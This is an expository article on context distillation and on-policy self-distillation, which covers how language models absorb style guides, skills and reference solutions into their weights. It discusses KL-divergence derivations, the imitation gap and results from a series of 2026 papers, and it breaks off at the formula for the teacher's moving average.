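# How a model absorbs outside guidance into its own abilities, and whether it can then exceed the original

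## What it means for a successor to absorb outside guidance

A magazine uses a language model to draft short news items, and pastes its style guide in front of every request. With the guide, the model writes "percent" rather than "%", spells out numbers below ten and drops honorifics. If a request omits the guide, the model reverts to its old style. The magazine then trains the model further, until a new version follows the house style without the guide. The new version has absorbed the guidance, or "internalised" it, as most papers put it.

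Language models often do better with outside help, such as instructions, retrieved documents, comments from a person, or a program that checks their answers. Training can move part of that help into the model. How much of it the model can absorb is a separate question from whether the trained model can then outperform the one that still has the help. The *original* is the model before such training, and the *successor* is the model after it. The *outside source* is whatever supplies the guidance, and the *aided original* is the original with that source available.

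### Basic terms

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The prompt is the text the model is given before it starts to answer. It shifts these probabilities for one exchange but doesn't change the weights, so the magazine must paste in its guide every time. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text. It changes the weights, so its effect lasts.

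Fine-tuning the model on the style guide itself mostly makes it more likely to write style guides, rather than to follow this one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses counting to illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt assigns a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not do so at the start of a fresh text, though it predicts the sequence once the counting begins. In the paper's notation, prompting with a context C gives P(X|C), the probability of a text X given C, while fine-tuning on C shifts the model's general distribution P(X) towards texts that resemble C. A model has absorbed C when it produces P(X|C) without C in the prompt.

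The usual tool is distillation, in which one model, the student, trains to match targets supplied by another, the teacher. The teacher is traditionally a large model and the student a small one. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, point out that a model can absorb a prompt without this difference in size. The teacher and student start with identical weights, but only the teacher sees the prompt, such as a style guide, and the student learns from the difference this makes. Information that only the teacher sees is called privileged context, and a copy of the model that uses it to teach is called a self-teacher.

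Training also needs a number for how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. Most of this work uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. Suppose a draft has reached "Prices rose by 12" and the teacher, with the guide, gives 0.9 to "percent" and 0.1 to "%", while the student gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), or about 0.37, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring it down. Swap the two models in the formula and the result is 0.51, so the order matters. With the teacher first, as Robert and Qader explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the student learns to cover everything that the teacher might write; with the student first, it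 tends to settle on one of the teacher's options.

A student model that learns only from the teacher's drafts gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy training, the student writes the draft and the teacher scores it token by token, so the feedback covers the mistakes the student actually makes.

### Four measurements

Say an editor marks drafts out of 100 for how well they keep to the house style. The scores here are invented.

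| | Without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 (original alone) | 70 (aided original) |
| Successor | 65 (successor alone) | 72 (successor with help) |

The guide raises the original's score by 30 points, from 40 to 70. The successor scores 65 without the guide, 25 points above the original alone, so it has absorbed five-sixths of that gain. The magazine would lose 5 points if it switched from the original with the guide to the successor without it. Giving the successor the guide adds 7 points, which suggests that some of the guidance, perhaps a rule for rare cases, is still only in the prompt. The successor also does slightly better with the guide than the original did, 72 against 70.

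That last comparison can reveal damage that a test of the successor alone would miss. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step with tools, and skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on records of work done with skills, after removing the steps that loaded general skills. The successor still needed specialised skills, but it called them up in only 13.2% of test cases, down from 50.0% before training. Mixing in some records that kept the loading step brought the rate back to 52.6%.

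Real results are less clear-cut than the invented ones. Snell and colleagues used written task instructions as guidance on ten language tasks and scored answers by their overlap with reference answers. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used lessons and precedents from an agent's own past attempts. *From Scoring to Acting* (Xia, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used retrieved skills. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and SearchQA tests question answering with a search tool.

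| Case | Original alone | Aided original | Successor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, ten language tasks | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ALFWorld, 8B model | 62.9 | 65.4 | 76.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues, SearchQA, 14B model | 35.4 | 41.4 | 38.7 |
| Xia and colleagues, ALFWorld, 7B model | 12.5 | 23.4 | 92.2 |

In the top row, the successor kept about three-quarters of the gain from the help. The starting score was only 9.0 because the original had no instructions specifying the task, so a good part of what the successor absorbed must have been simply which task to do. On SearchQA the successor absorbed only part of the help, gaining 3.3 points where the help itself was worth 6. Zhou and colleagues also ran the successor with the help restored, and concluded that on SearchQA the help stays useful at run time but does not pass effectively into the weights.

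The large gain in the bottom row, from 12.5 to 92.2, needs the most careful interpretation. Xia and colleagues also trained the same model without any skills, using plain reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and it reached 81.2. The model could therefore make most of the gain without ever seeing the outside source. The gap between the original alone and the successor alone includes every effect of training, and absorption is only one possible effect.

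### Four senses of "exceed"

Claims that a successor "surpasses" its predecessor can mean very different things.

Beating the original alone is the weakest of them, because any training that works at all will achieve it. The magazine's successor does so, scoring 65 against the original's 40.

Beating the aided original is harder. The magazine's successor scored 65 without the guide, below the aided original's 70, and its 72 does not count because the guide was back in the prompt. Snell and colleagues treat the teacher's score as generally an upper bound on the student's. They allow one exception, when a student absorbs several prompts at once and no teacher holding only one of them can outperform it. Zhou and colleagues' successor did beat the aided original on ALFWorld, 76.6 to 65.4. But it had also been through ten rounds of training on 200 tasks each, with a self-teacher that could see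 how each attempt turned out, and the aided original had no such practice.

A successor beats the source itself if it outperforms whoever or whatever gave the guidance. This comparison makes sense when the source is a human editor or another model, but not when it is a style guide or a program that only marks answers, because neither can do the task being tested. The source's own score can also be lower than the aided original's. For example, an adviser who would score 50 unassisted may still lift a model from 40 to 70, and a successor that scores 65 then beats its adviser but not the aided original. Askell and colleagues raised an early concern about whether a model can beat its source. They suggested that prompts may only teach a model to imitate some blend of its training data, and so may never help it exceed the performance shown there.

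A successor may also solve problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. A higher single-try score is not enough to show this, because an answer that the original found once in twenty tries may now simply come up first. To rule this out, researchers let the original try many times and report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. However, no finite k can prove that the original would never succeed. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on its own written explanations of its attempts. They chose programming tasks on which the original had failed all 64 attempts and trained a separate successor on each. Two of these successors reached success rates of 1.75% and 3.29% on the tasks they were trained on. Yet a model with a 3.29% success rate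 would still fail 64 times in a row in about one case out of eight, and a model with a 1.75% rate in about one out of three, so 64 failures are weak evidence that the original's own rate was zero.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a strict definition of absorbing outside guidance. A task depends essentially on an outside source if some procedure can solve it using the original's resources together with the source, but no procedure can solve it using the original's resources alone. A successor internalises the task if it can solve it without separate access to the source. Lu notes that one particular original's failure at a task does not prove that no procedure could solve it with the same resources. Lu also requires a strictly stronger successor to keep everything the original could do, a condition that benchmark tables tend to omit.

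### From privileged information to self-teachers

The idea is older than language models. In 2009 Vapnik and Vashist proposed learning using privileged information, in which a learner gets extra notes on each example during training but not afterwards. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a learner that must tell from a biopsy image whether tissue is cancerous, and that also has an oncologist's report on each image during training. Teaching it to predict the report and then diagnose from that would add a step that is probably harder than the diagnosis itself.

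Lopez-Paz and colleagues instead combined privileged information with distillation. They first trained a teacher to diagnose from the reports and to give its confidence for each case, such as 0.8 cancerous, rather than a flat yes or no. They then trained a student that saw only images on a weighted mixture of the true diagnoses and the teacher's confidences. In the favourable case, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so a thousand examples can give the accuracy that would otherwise require a million. The weighting also affects whether the student can exceed the teacher. A student that only imitates follows the rule "whatever my teacher could not do, I will not do", while some weight on the true diagnoses lets it fall back on ordinary learning. Even so, a student may be unable to fully copy a teacher whose choices depend on information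 the student cannot see. Researchers call this loss the imitation gap.

Askell and colleagues applied the approach to language-model prompts in 2021 and called it context distillation. Their 4,600-word prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Using a large body of ordinary text, they trained the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it gave with it. This freed the space the prompt had taken up in the context window. Contractors who compared the prompted and distilled models preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which the researchers call weak evidence of a small loss. A year later, Snell and colleagues extended the method to explanations, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

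Self-teachers spread quickly in 2026. Robert and Qader, whose review runs to August, counted more than two hundred works about on-policy self-distillation alone, with image-and-text models and tool-using agents as the largest branches. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) still names standing instructions, such as safety prompts, as prime candidates for absorption. But much of the newer work gives the self-teacher information specific to each problem. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that a critique following the student's reasoning step by step did 5.27 points better than a reference solution. For learning facts from articles, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports 89% accuracy when the self-teacher sees the article and a worked answer, compared with 75% when it sees only the article.

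The kind of guidance changes what the aided original represents. With a style guide in the prompt, the aided original is a system the magazine could keep using. If the prompt instead contains the answer to each question, the original can score well by copying, so a successor that scores lower has not necessarily failed at anything.

### Eliciting a behaviour and acquiring it

Several 2026 papers distinguish between two things a good score can reflect. Xia and colleagues write that outside information often brings "temporary capability elicitation rather than lasting acquisition", meaning that the behaviour fades once the information is removed. In the magazine's figures, the rise from 40 to 70 is elicitation, and only the successor's score of 65 without the guide can be evidence of acquisition.

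The distinction matters in practice because guidance is so often missing. Of about 3.35 million agent records that Liu and colleagues collected, only 3.2% contained a skill that the agent loaded before acting. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that storing guidance more conveniently does not close the gap either. It compares external memory to a lookup table and absorbed knowledge to a function that also handles new inputs. This comparison slightly understates what external memory can do. The paper acknowledges that a model with fixed weights can apply a general rule it finds in its prompt. On some tasks, methods that keep knowledge in the prompt also perform better. However, the model cannot retain the rule once the text that states it is gone.

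Lu points out that a successor that runs without its teacher still owes its ability to the information and design that went into building it. A low score for the successor alone doesn't necessarily mean that the skill is gone. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) reports that models that absorb one skill after another can lose the link from a request to the right skill, yet still be able to carry the skill out once something reactivates it. If a magazine's successor slips back to "%", it is worth trying a one-line reminder before concluding that the training has worn off.

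## Which outside information a model can absorb

The magazine's style guide is the same for every news item. Most other outside help varies from request to request, and how it varies largely determines whether training can build it into the model's weights.

### Rules, facts and case answers

Some guidance is a rule that holds for every input. For example, the rule "Write 'percent'" applies to an item about inflation and to one about voter turnout.

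Other guidance supplies a fact or method that the input requires but doesn't contain, such as a company's registered name or the formula for adjusting wages for inflation. The fact or method varies from input to input, but you can tell from each input which one is needed. A writer who has learned the company's name therefore no longer needs a note supplying it.

A case answer applies to only one input. It might be the solution to a maths problem, or an editor's note that a particular item is for the American edition. The solution is no use for the next problem, and the next item may be for the British edition.

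*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) uses the symbol C for whatever the teacher sees, and the training procedure is the same whether C is an instruction, a document or a reference answer. The student then has to do well on new pairs of C and question. A rule is the same in every pair, but the answer to a specific case is new each time, so the student has to arrive at it some way other than recalling it from training.

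*The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* compared self-distillation across several tasks and found that its success depended on this difference. Absorbing a fixed system prompt did not reduce accuracy. On two benchmarks of conversational style, self-distillation also converged faster than two common reinforcement-learning methods given the same number of samples. Self-distillation failed on maths problems, where the teacher saw the answer to each one.

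One document can mix these kinds of guidance. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) points out that a reference solution combines reusable mathematical relations with a particular final answer, wording and set of calculations. For example, a worked solution to a compound interest problem contains a reusable formula and a figure specific to that problem, such as £1,102.50.

### The imitation gap

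Robotics researchers encountered this problem before language-model researchers did. Robert and Qader describe a self-driving project in which one agent learned to drive while seeing the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent with only a camera then imitated it. This worked because the camera image showed what the first agent knew. They contrast it with a 2021 result by Weihs and colleagues that if a teacher acts on something the student cannot observe, imitation averages that information away, and the resulting behaviour can be provably poor.

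Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove a version of this for language models, and connect it to work by Swamy and colleagues (2022) on imitation with contexts that the learner doesn't observe. Let z stand for everything the student sees, which is the request and the text so far, and let R stand for the hidden context. The teacher's distribution over the next token is q(·|z,R). The student's is p(·|z), with no R in it. Training minimises the KL divergence, with the teacher first, averaged over the contexts that could accompany z:

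L(p) = E_R [ KL( q(·|z,R) ‖ p(·|z) ) ].

Now let q̄(·|z) be the average of the teacher's distributions over those contexts. Because log(q/p) = log(q/q̄) + log(q̄/p), the loss splits into two terms:

L(p) = E_R [ KL( q(·|z,R) ‖ q̄(·|z) ) ] + KL( q̄(·|z) ‖ p(·|z) ).

Only the second term depends on the student, and it is zero when p equals q̄, so the best possible student reproduces the average teacher. The student cannot change the first term, which is the mutual information between the teacher's token and the hidden context, I(A;R|Z=z). This is how much an observer who already knows z would learn about the context from the teacher's choice of token.

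Suppose half the magazine's items go to each edition and nothing in the copy shows which. A teacher that sees the editor's note gives 0.9 to the matching spelling, "colour" or "color", and 0.1 to the other. The average is 0.5 for each, so the best student in effect tosses a coin. Its remaining loss is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A student that always gave "colour" 0.9 would match the teacher perfectly on British items and do so badly on American ones that its average loss would be 0.88. The coin-tossing student is also less certain than its teacher. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, comes to 0.69 for the student and 0.33 for the teacher, and the difference is again 0.37.

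The divergence also started at 0.37 in the earlier "percent" example, but every item there used the same guide. The average teacher was therefore the same as the actual teacher, and training could reduce the loss to zero. The loss could also reach zero here if the copy always named the edition. A company's name leaves no gap either, because it is fixed once the item is known, though the name must still have appeared in the model's training.

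Some methods put the student first in the divergence. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* notes that the best student is then the geometric mean of the teachers. This can favour an option that none of them favours. Suppose the teacher gives 0.89 to "colour", 0.01 to "color" and 0.10 to "shade" with the British note, and the American note swaps the probabilities of the two spellings. Ordinary averaging gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The geometric mean gives each word about a third, with "shade" slightly ahead, although the teacher gave it only 0.10 with either note.

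### Missing information or missing computation

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to reasoning problems with reference solutions and concludes that the student can never close the gap, whatever its capacity. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim. Both assume that several different references could accompany the same problem, because only then can the mutual information be above zero. If a dataset pairs each problem with exactly one solution, the problem determines the solution, and the formula gives a gap of zero.

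Yang and colleagues anticipate this and argue that even a single reference remains uncertain to a student that can neither see it nor derive it. This reasonably describes a limited student, but it no longer supports a limit that holds for students of any capacity. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and say that a sufficiently capable student could in principle infer the reference from the problem.

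Even when several references exist, the irreducible part may not matter much. One solution to 17 × 24 adds 340 and 68, and another adds 240 and 168. The student cannot tell which one the teacher saw, so it cannot match the teacher's intermediate steps exactly. But both solutions end in 408, and so does their average. If the student gets the product wrong, it lacks the ability to do the calculation in the space it has.

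There is some direct evidence that computation is the obstacle. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) selected problems that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had failed in all four attempts at answering directly. The same model solved them 62% of the time when it could reason at length first. They then trained the model, giving the teacher different references. A polished solution raised accuracy by 3.10 points, but using no reference raised it by 1.80, and using the answer to a different problem raised it by 1.67. More than half of the improvement therefore came without any information about the problem. They suggest that the student was mostly gaining better access to reasoning it could already do.

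The gap can still do damage in practice. When Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a self-teacher that saw reference solutions, accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. Meanwhile, the model increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. The researchers attribute this to the individual training updates. On average, the updates pull the student towards the average teacher, but each one uses a single reference and also pulls the student towards that reference. These extra pulls cancel out on average, but they don't shrink as the student improves. Late in training they outweigh the pull towards the average teacher, and the student starts to memorise links between problems and their references.

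Yang and colleagues also found that the divergence between teacher and student soon stopped falling, whereas it fell steadily when a separate teacher saw the same input as the student. They think this plateau confirms that the gap is irreducible. But a student that couldn't do the calculation would produce much the same curve, so we can't tell from the plateau which obstacle caused it.

### How much the reference helps

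Hossain and colleagues measured the teacher's advantage directly. They took the student's own attempts at maths problems, cut each one off at points between 10% and 90% of its length, and let the model continue from there. Depending on the run, they gave it the reference solution, only the final answer, an unrelated solution, an empty reference or nothing extra. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

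| What the model saw | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Correct attempts, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 77 | 67 | 99 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 59 | 98 |
| Unrelated solution | 32 | 37 | 91 |
| Empty reference | 37 | 41 | 94 |
| Nothing extra (the student) | 37 | 50 | 95 |

On attempts that had originally ended in a wrong answer, the reference raised the smaller model's recovery rate from 37% to 77%. Empty and unrelated references did not raise it, so the increase must come from the reference's content. The final answer alone raised the rate to 61%, though some of that gain may come only from steering towards a known number. Attempts that had originally ended correctly left little room for improvement.

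The student's unaided recovery rate rose from 37% to 50% with the larger model. This fits the idea that computation is the obstacle, since extra parameters wouldn't give the model access to an editor's private note. But each model was continuing its own failures, so the two models' results come from different attempts. Hossain and colleagues put the teacher's advantage at 40 points for the smaller model and 17 for the larger. However, the larger model did worse with an empty reference than with nothing extra, so the added prompt text itself seems to have hurt it. Measured against the empty reference, the advantage shrinks less, from 40 points to 26.

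The OASIS paper argues that standard self-distillation misdirects most of its training, because about 70% of the attempts it trains on never reach a correct answer. OASIS trains only on attempts that a verifier has marked correct, and usually shows the teacher one of the student's failed attempts instead of a written solution. On three competition-maths benchmarks, it gained 3.64 points over the original model at 1.7 billion parameters, 3.84 at 4 billion and 3.19 at 8 billion, compared with 3.05, 1.98 and 0.14 for the standard method.

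That last figure depends on the training budget. With a larger batch and up to twice as many steps, the standard method reached 64.8% at 8 billion parameters, about 2 points above the original and 1 below OASIS. OASIS also generated nearly sixteen times as many tokens at the smallest model size. All the results come from one model family, and those for the two larger sizes come from single training runs. The training also matches the theory only loosely, because the code caps how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss. On failed attempts, this cap removed 94% of the positive part of the divergence that the proof describes.

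Other work disagrees about whether failures are worth training on. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues restricted distillation to problems the student currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even as the divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. The same procedure gained 4.6 points when failures didn't dominate the training set. But Robert and Qader report an analysis by Armandpour and colleagues in which distillation helped mainly on erroneous attempts. Both findings could be right if it is worth correcting occasional slips on manageable problems but not failures on problems far beyond the student, though neither study tested this.

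### Situations that look alike

Lu gives a condition, independent of training, for when a decision rule can be right in every situation. Let v(w) be everything a rule can observe in situation w, and let ℓ(w) be the answer that situation requires. Such a rule exists exactly when any two situations with the same v also have the same ℓ. A rule gives the same output for the same observation, so if two situations look alike but need different answers, it must get at least one wrong. If all situations that look alike share an answer, the rule can assign that answer to each observation.

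In Lu's example, a person privately chooses 0 or 1, and the correct output is whatever they chose. Nothing else reveals the choice, so no model can guarantee the right output without a message from that person. Additional reasoning or synthetic training data doesn't help if it comes only from what the model already observes, because it will be the same whether the person chose 0 or 1. If the choice stays fixed, one truthful message is enough for a developer to build it into the model, but if the person chooses again for each request, the model needs a new message each time.

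The condition covers only exact answers. If 95% of the magazine's items were for the British edition, a model that always wrote "colour" would be right 95% of the time, which the editors might accept. The condition also guarantees only that a rule exists, not that anyone can find or run it. Maths problems with a single correct answer meet the condition, but models still fail them.

### Choosing what to transfer

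*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 configurations of privileged information on three agent benchmarks with three student models. The better predictor of what a student would learn was whether, before training, the teacher disagreed with the student most strongly at the steps where the student had gone wrong. How much the information improved the teacher's own performance was a poor predictor.

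Li and colleagues treat strong disagreement as a warning that the hidden information has distorted the teacher, so they weaken its influence at those tokens. That makes sense for case answers, but when the hidden information is a style guide, the disagreement over "percent" is what the student should learn. It is more informative to vary only the hidden context and see whether the teacher's output changes.

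Before training, a developer can work through these checks:

1. Compare the guidance across a large sample of requests. If it never changes, it is a good candidate for absorption.
2. If it does change, look for requests that look the same to the model but need different outputs. Keep that part of the guidance outside the model, or add the missing detail to the request, for instance a field that names the edition.
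3. Split documents that mix reusable methods with case answers, and train on the methods.
4. Take one request, pair it with several contexts that could plausibly accompany it, and compare the teacher's outputs. Their average divergence from their own mean estimates the loss that training cannot remove.
5. Let the original try without the guidance, with more attempts and more room to reason. If it sometimes succeeds, it probably lacks computation rather than information, and training may help.
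6. Run the original with the real guidance, with an empty reference and with an unrelated one. Credit the content only with the improvement over the two controls.
7. Check how often the guidance goes out of date. Facts that change faster than the magazine can retrain its model should stay in the prompt or a document store.

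## Training a model to act as if the guidance were still in its prompt

Suppose the magazine decides to build its style guide into the model. It needs the guide, a few thousand ordinary requests for news items, and the original model. Nobody has to write sample answers, because the original model already follows the guide when the guide is in its prompt. Training has to produce the same behaviour when the guide is absent. Either the teacher or the student can write the drafts used in training.

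### Learning from the teacher's drafts

In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes them:

1. Put the guide in front of each request and have the original write the item.
2. Throw out items that break the guide, if there is a cheap way to find them.
3. Delete the guide from each record, leaving a plain request and an item in house style.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, so that it gives more probability to each token of the item.

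Step 4 minimises −log p(item | request), averaged over the teacher's drafts. That average equals KL(teacher ‖ student) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student, so ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards the teacher without computing the teacher's probabilities. A variant stores those probabilities and trains the student on them directly. This gives the student more information, because a draft shows only that the teacher wrote "percent", while the probabilities also show how likely "%" was.

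This form is simple and cheap. The magazine generates the drafts once, can read them before training, and can use any standard fine-tuning service. But the student model is never trained on drafts it wrote itself.

### Learning from the student's drafts

The on-policy form repeats this loop:

1. Draw a request x and the context c that goes with it. For a style guide, c is always the same.
2. Have the student write an answer y from x alone.
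3. Give the teacher c and x, followed by the student's answer, and read off the teacher's probabilities at every position. The teacher writes nothing.
4. Read off the student's probabilities at the same positions, without c.
5. Compute the divergence at each position and average over the answer.
6. Adjust the student's weights to reduce this average, treating the answer and the teacher's probabilities as fixed.
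7. Start again with a new draft from the updated student.

With p_T for the teacher, p_S for the student and y_<t for the tokens before position t, the loss is

L = E_(x,c) E_(y∼p_S(·|x)) [ (1/|y|) · Σ_t D( p_T(·|c,x,y_<t), p_S(·|x,y_<t) ) ],

where D is a divergence, usually KL in one direction or the other.

Suppose the student has written "Prices rose by 12" and only three continuations are possible. The table shows one update with KL(p_T ‖ p_S) as the loss, where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The slope of this loss with respect to a token's logit is p_S − p_T, so the update moves each logit in proportion to p_T − p_S, and here by exactly that amount.

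| Next token | Student | Teacher | Term in the loss | Change in logit | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| percent | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.50 | 0.52 |
| % | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.18 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| points | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The divergence falls from 0.61 to 0.21. In a real model, the update changes weights that every position shares, so one token never moves this neatly on its own.

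Suppose the student wrote "%". The teacher then scores the next position after "Prices rose by 12%", so the student also learns how to continue after its own mistake. A version of the method that needs less computation scores only the token the student wrote, using log p_T − log p_S, which here is ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. This score makes the student less likely to write "%", but doesn't show it what to write instead. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on a 4-billion-parameter model in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. With the full set of probabilities, the model solved 84.1% of competition problems in at least one of eight attempts on one benchmark and 60.0% on another, compared with 82.1% and 57.3% with the single-token score.

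*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* shows that training on that score is equivalent, on average, to reinforcement learning in which the reward is how much more likely the answer becomes once the model sees the context. For this to be useful, the teacher has to do the task well without straying far from how the model already writes.

### Three founding experiments

Three methods from early 2026 use this loop: on-policy context distillation (OPCD), from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026); on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), from Zhao and colleagues; and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from the continual-learning paper.

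| | OPCD | OPSD | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the teacher sees | General notes or a system prompt | The reference solution to the problem | An expert's answer to the request |
| Teacher's weights | Frozen | Frozen | Slow average of the student's |
| Divergence | Student first | Teacher first, with a cap | Student first |

OPCD is closest to the magazine's case because its guidance applies to many requests. For the maths notes, Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve thirty problems and write general lessons from each solution, without telling it whether the solution was right. One lesson was that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. Pasting in the raw solutions instead lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%. The team made notes the same way for two grid puzzles, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, and used existing system prompts for medical questions and for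 spotting harmful messages. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The maths and puzzle rows use the notes that scored best in a preliminary test.

| Task and model | Original alone | Aided original | Off-policy successor | OPCD successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
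| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Both kinds of successor beat the aided original in every row. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra problems the student practised on during training, which the aided original never saw. The difference between the two successors is smaller and less certain. On Sokoban it is three games out of 128. For maths and the puzzles, the team saved a version every two steps and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the scores. The off-policy baseline also used the opposite direction of KL, so the difference can't be attributed to off-policy training alone.

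Training on the student's own drafts may matter more for what the student retains. When a 3-billion-parameter model absorbed the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the student trained on its own drafts (on-policy) kept its medical accuracy and scored about 4 points higher than the off-policy student.

Zhao and colleagues used OPSD to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on up to 30,000 maths problems with worked solutions. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, its solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, which makes the teacher less likely to simply predict the solution's wording. They compared OPSD with ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions and with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces the better ones.

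On AIME 2025, a set of thirty competition problems, the smallest model's score, averaged over twelve attempts per problem, rose from 36.7% to a peak of 43.9% at step 50, then fell to 41.1% by step 100, the end of the run. Averaged over three competitions, the step-100 models scored 42.5%, 61.4% and 63.4% in order of size, compared with 37.1%, 61.2% and 61.8% for the originals. GRPO's best checkpoints scored 37.7%, 62.7% and 64.0%. OPSD clearly outperformed GRPO only with the smallest model. OPSD's best checkpoints also scored higher than GRPO's at the larger sizes, but by a point or less.

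SDFT starts from expert answers, which many organisations already have. In a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5-7B got 42% right on its own and 100% with the matching expert answer in its prompt. The prompted model, which serves as the teacher, also stayed close to the original model, diverging by 0.68 nats compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the expert answers. The researchers then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It kept each skill as it learned the next when trained with SDFT, whereas its earlier skills declined under ordinary fine-tuning.

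This experiment gives better evidence for on-policy training than the OPCD comparison does, because the researchers also tried two off-policy ways of learning from the same teacher on the tool-use task, and both did worse than SDFT. But SDFT depends on the model being able to make good use of an example in its prompt. On science questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion.

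### The direction of the divergence

OPCD and SDFT put the student first in the KL divergence and OPSD puts the teacher first, and all three report gains. The choice matters most for words that the student hardly ever uses. Suppose the guide asks for "Türkiye", to which the student gives 0.001, with 0.999 for "Turkey", while the teacher gives 0.9 and 0.1. With the teacher first, the push on the logit of "Türkiye" is p_T − p_S, or about 0.9. With the student first, the push is

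p_S · ( KL(p_S‖p_T) − log(p_S/p_T) ),

which comes to about 0.009. The student's own small probability multiplies the whole expression, so training starts a hundred times more slowly.

The same multiplication can be useful. Tokens that the student would almost never write have little effect on the student-first loss, so Ye and colleagues could ignore all but the student's 256 most likely tokens at each position. The multiplication also lets a small model settle on options it can carry out.

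When Zhao and colleagues tried both directions with their smallest model on AIME 2025, the student-first version reached 37.5% at step 50 but fell to 35.0% by step 100, below the original. This result comes from only one model and thirty problems. Robert and Qader describe earlier work on translation, summarisation and arithmetic in which the student-first direction gave the best scores but the least varied output. They also describe a compromise by Jin and colleagues, which uses the student-first loss everywhere and adds the teacher-first loss only where the teacher is uncertain. For a style guide, where most choices have one right answer, I expect variety to matter less than unfamiliar words, so teacher-first looks like the safer start.

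### Freezing or updating the teacher

A frozen teacher keeps the original model's weights throughout training, so the student has nothing left to learn once it matches the teacher. That is the goal when the guidance is a style guide. But a student learning to reason might still improve, because a better model could make better use of the same reference solution. The obvious remedy is to use the current student, with the guidance in its prompt, as the teacher, so that the teacher changes along with the student.

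Training is unstable when the teacher changes along with the student. In the Sokoban experiment, Ye and colleagues got 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a changing one. On medical questions, the figures were 56.8% and 50.0%. Any error the student picks up also enters the teacher, which then marks the error as correct.

SDFT uses a compromise called an exponential moving average. After each step, the teacher's weights become

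θ_T ← ρ·θ_T + (1 − ρ)·θ_S,

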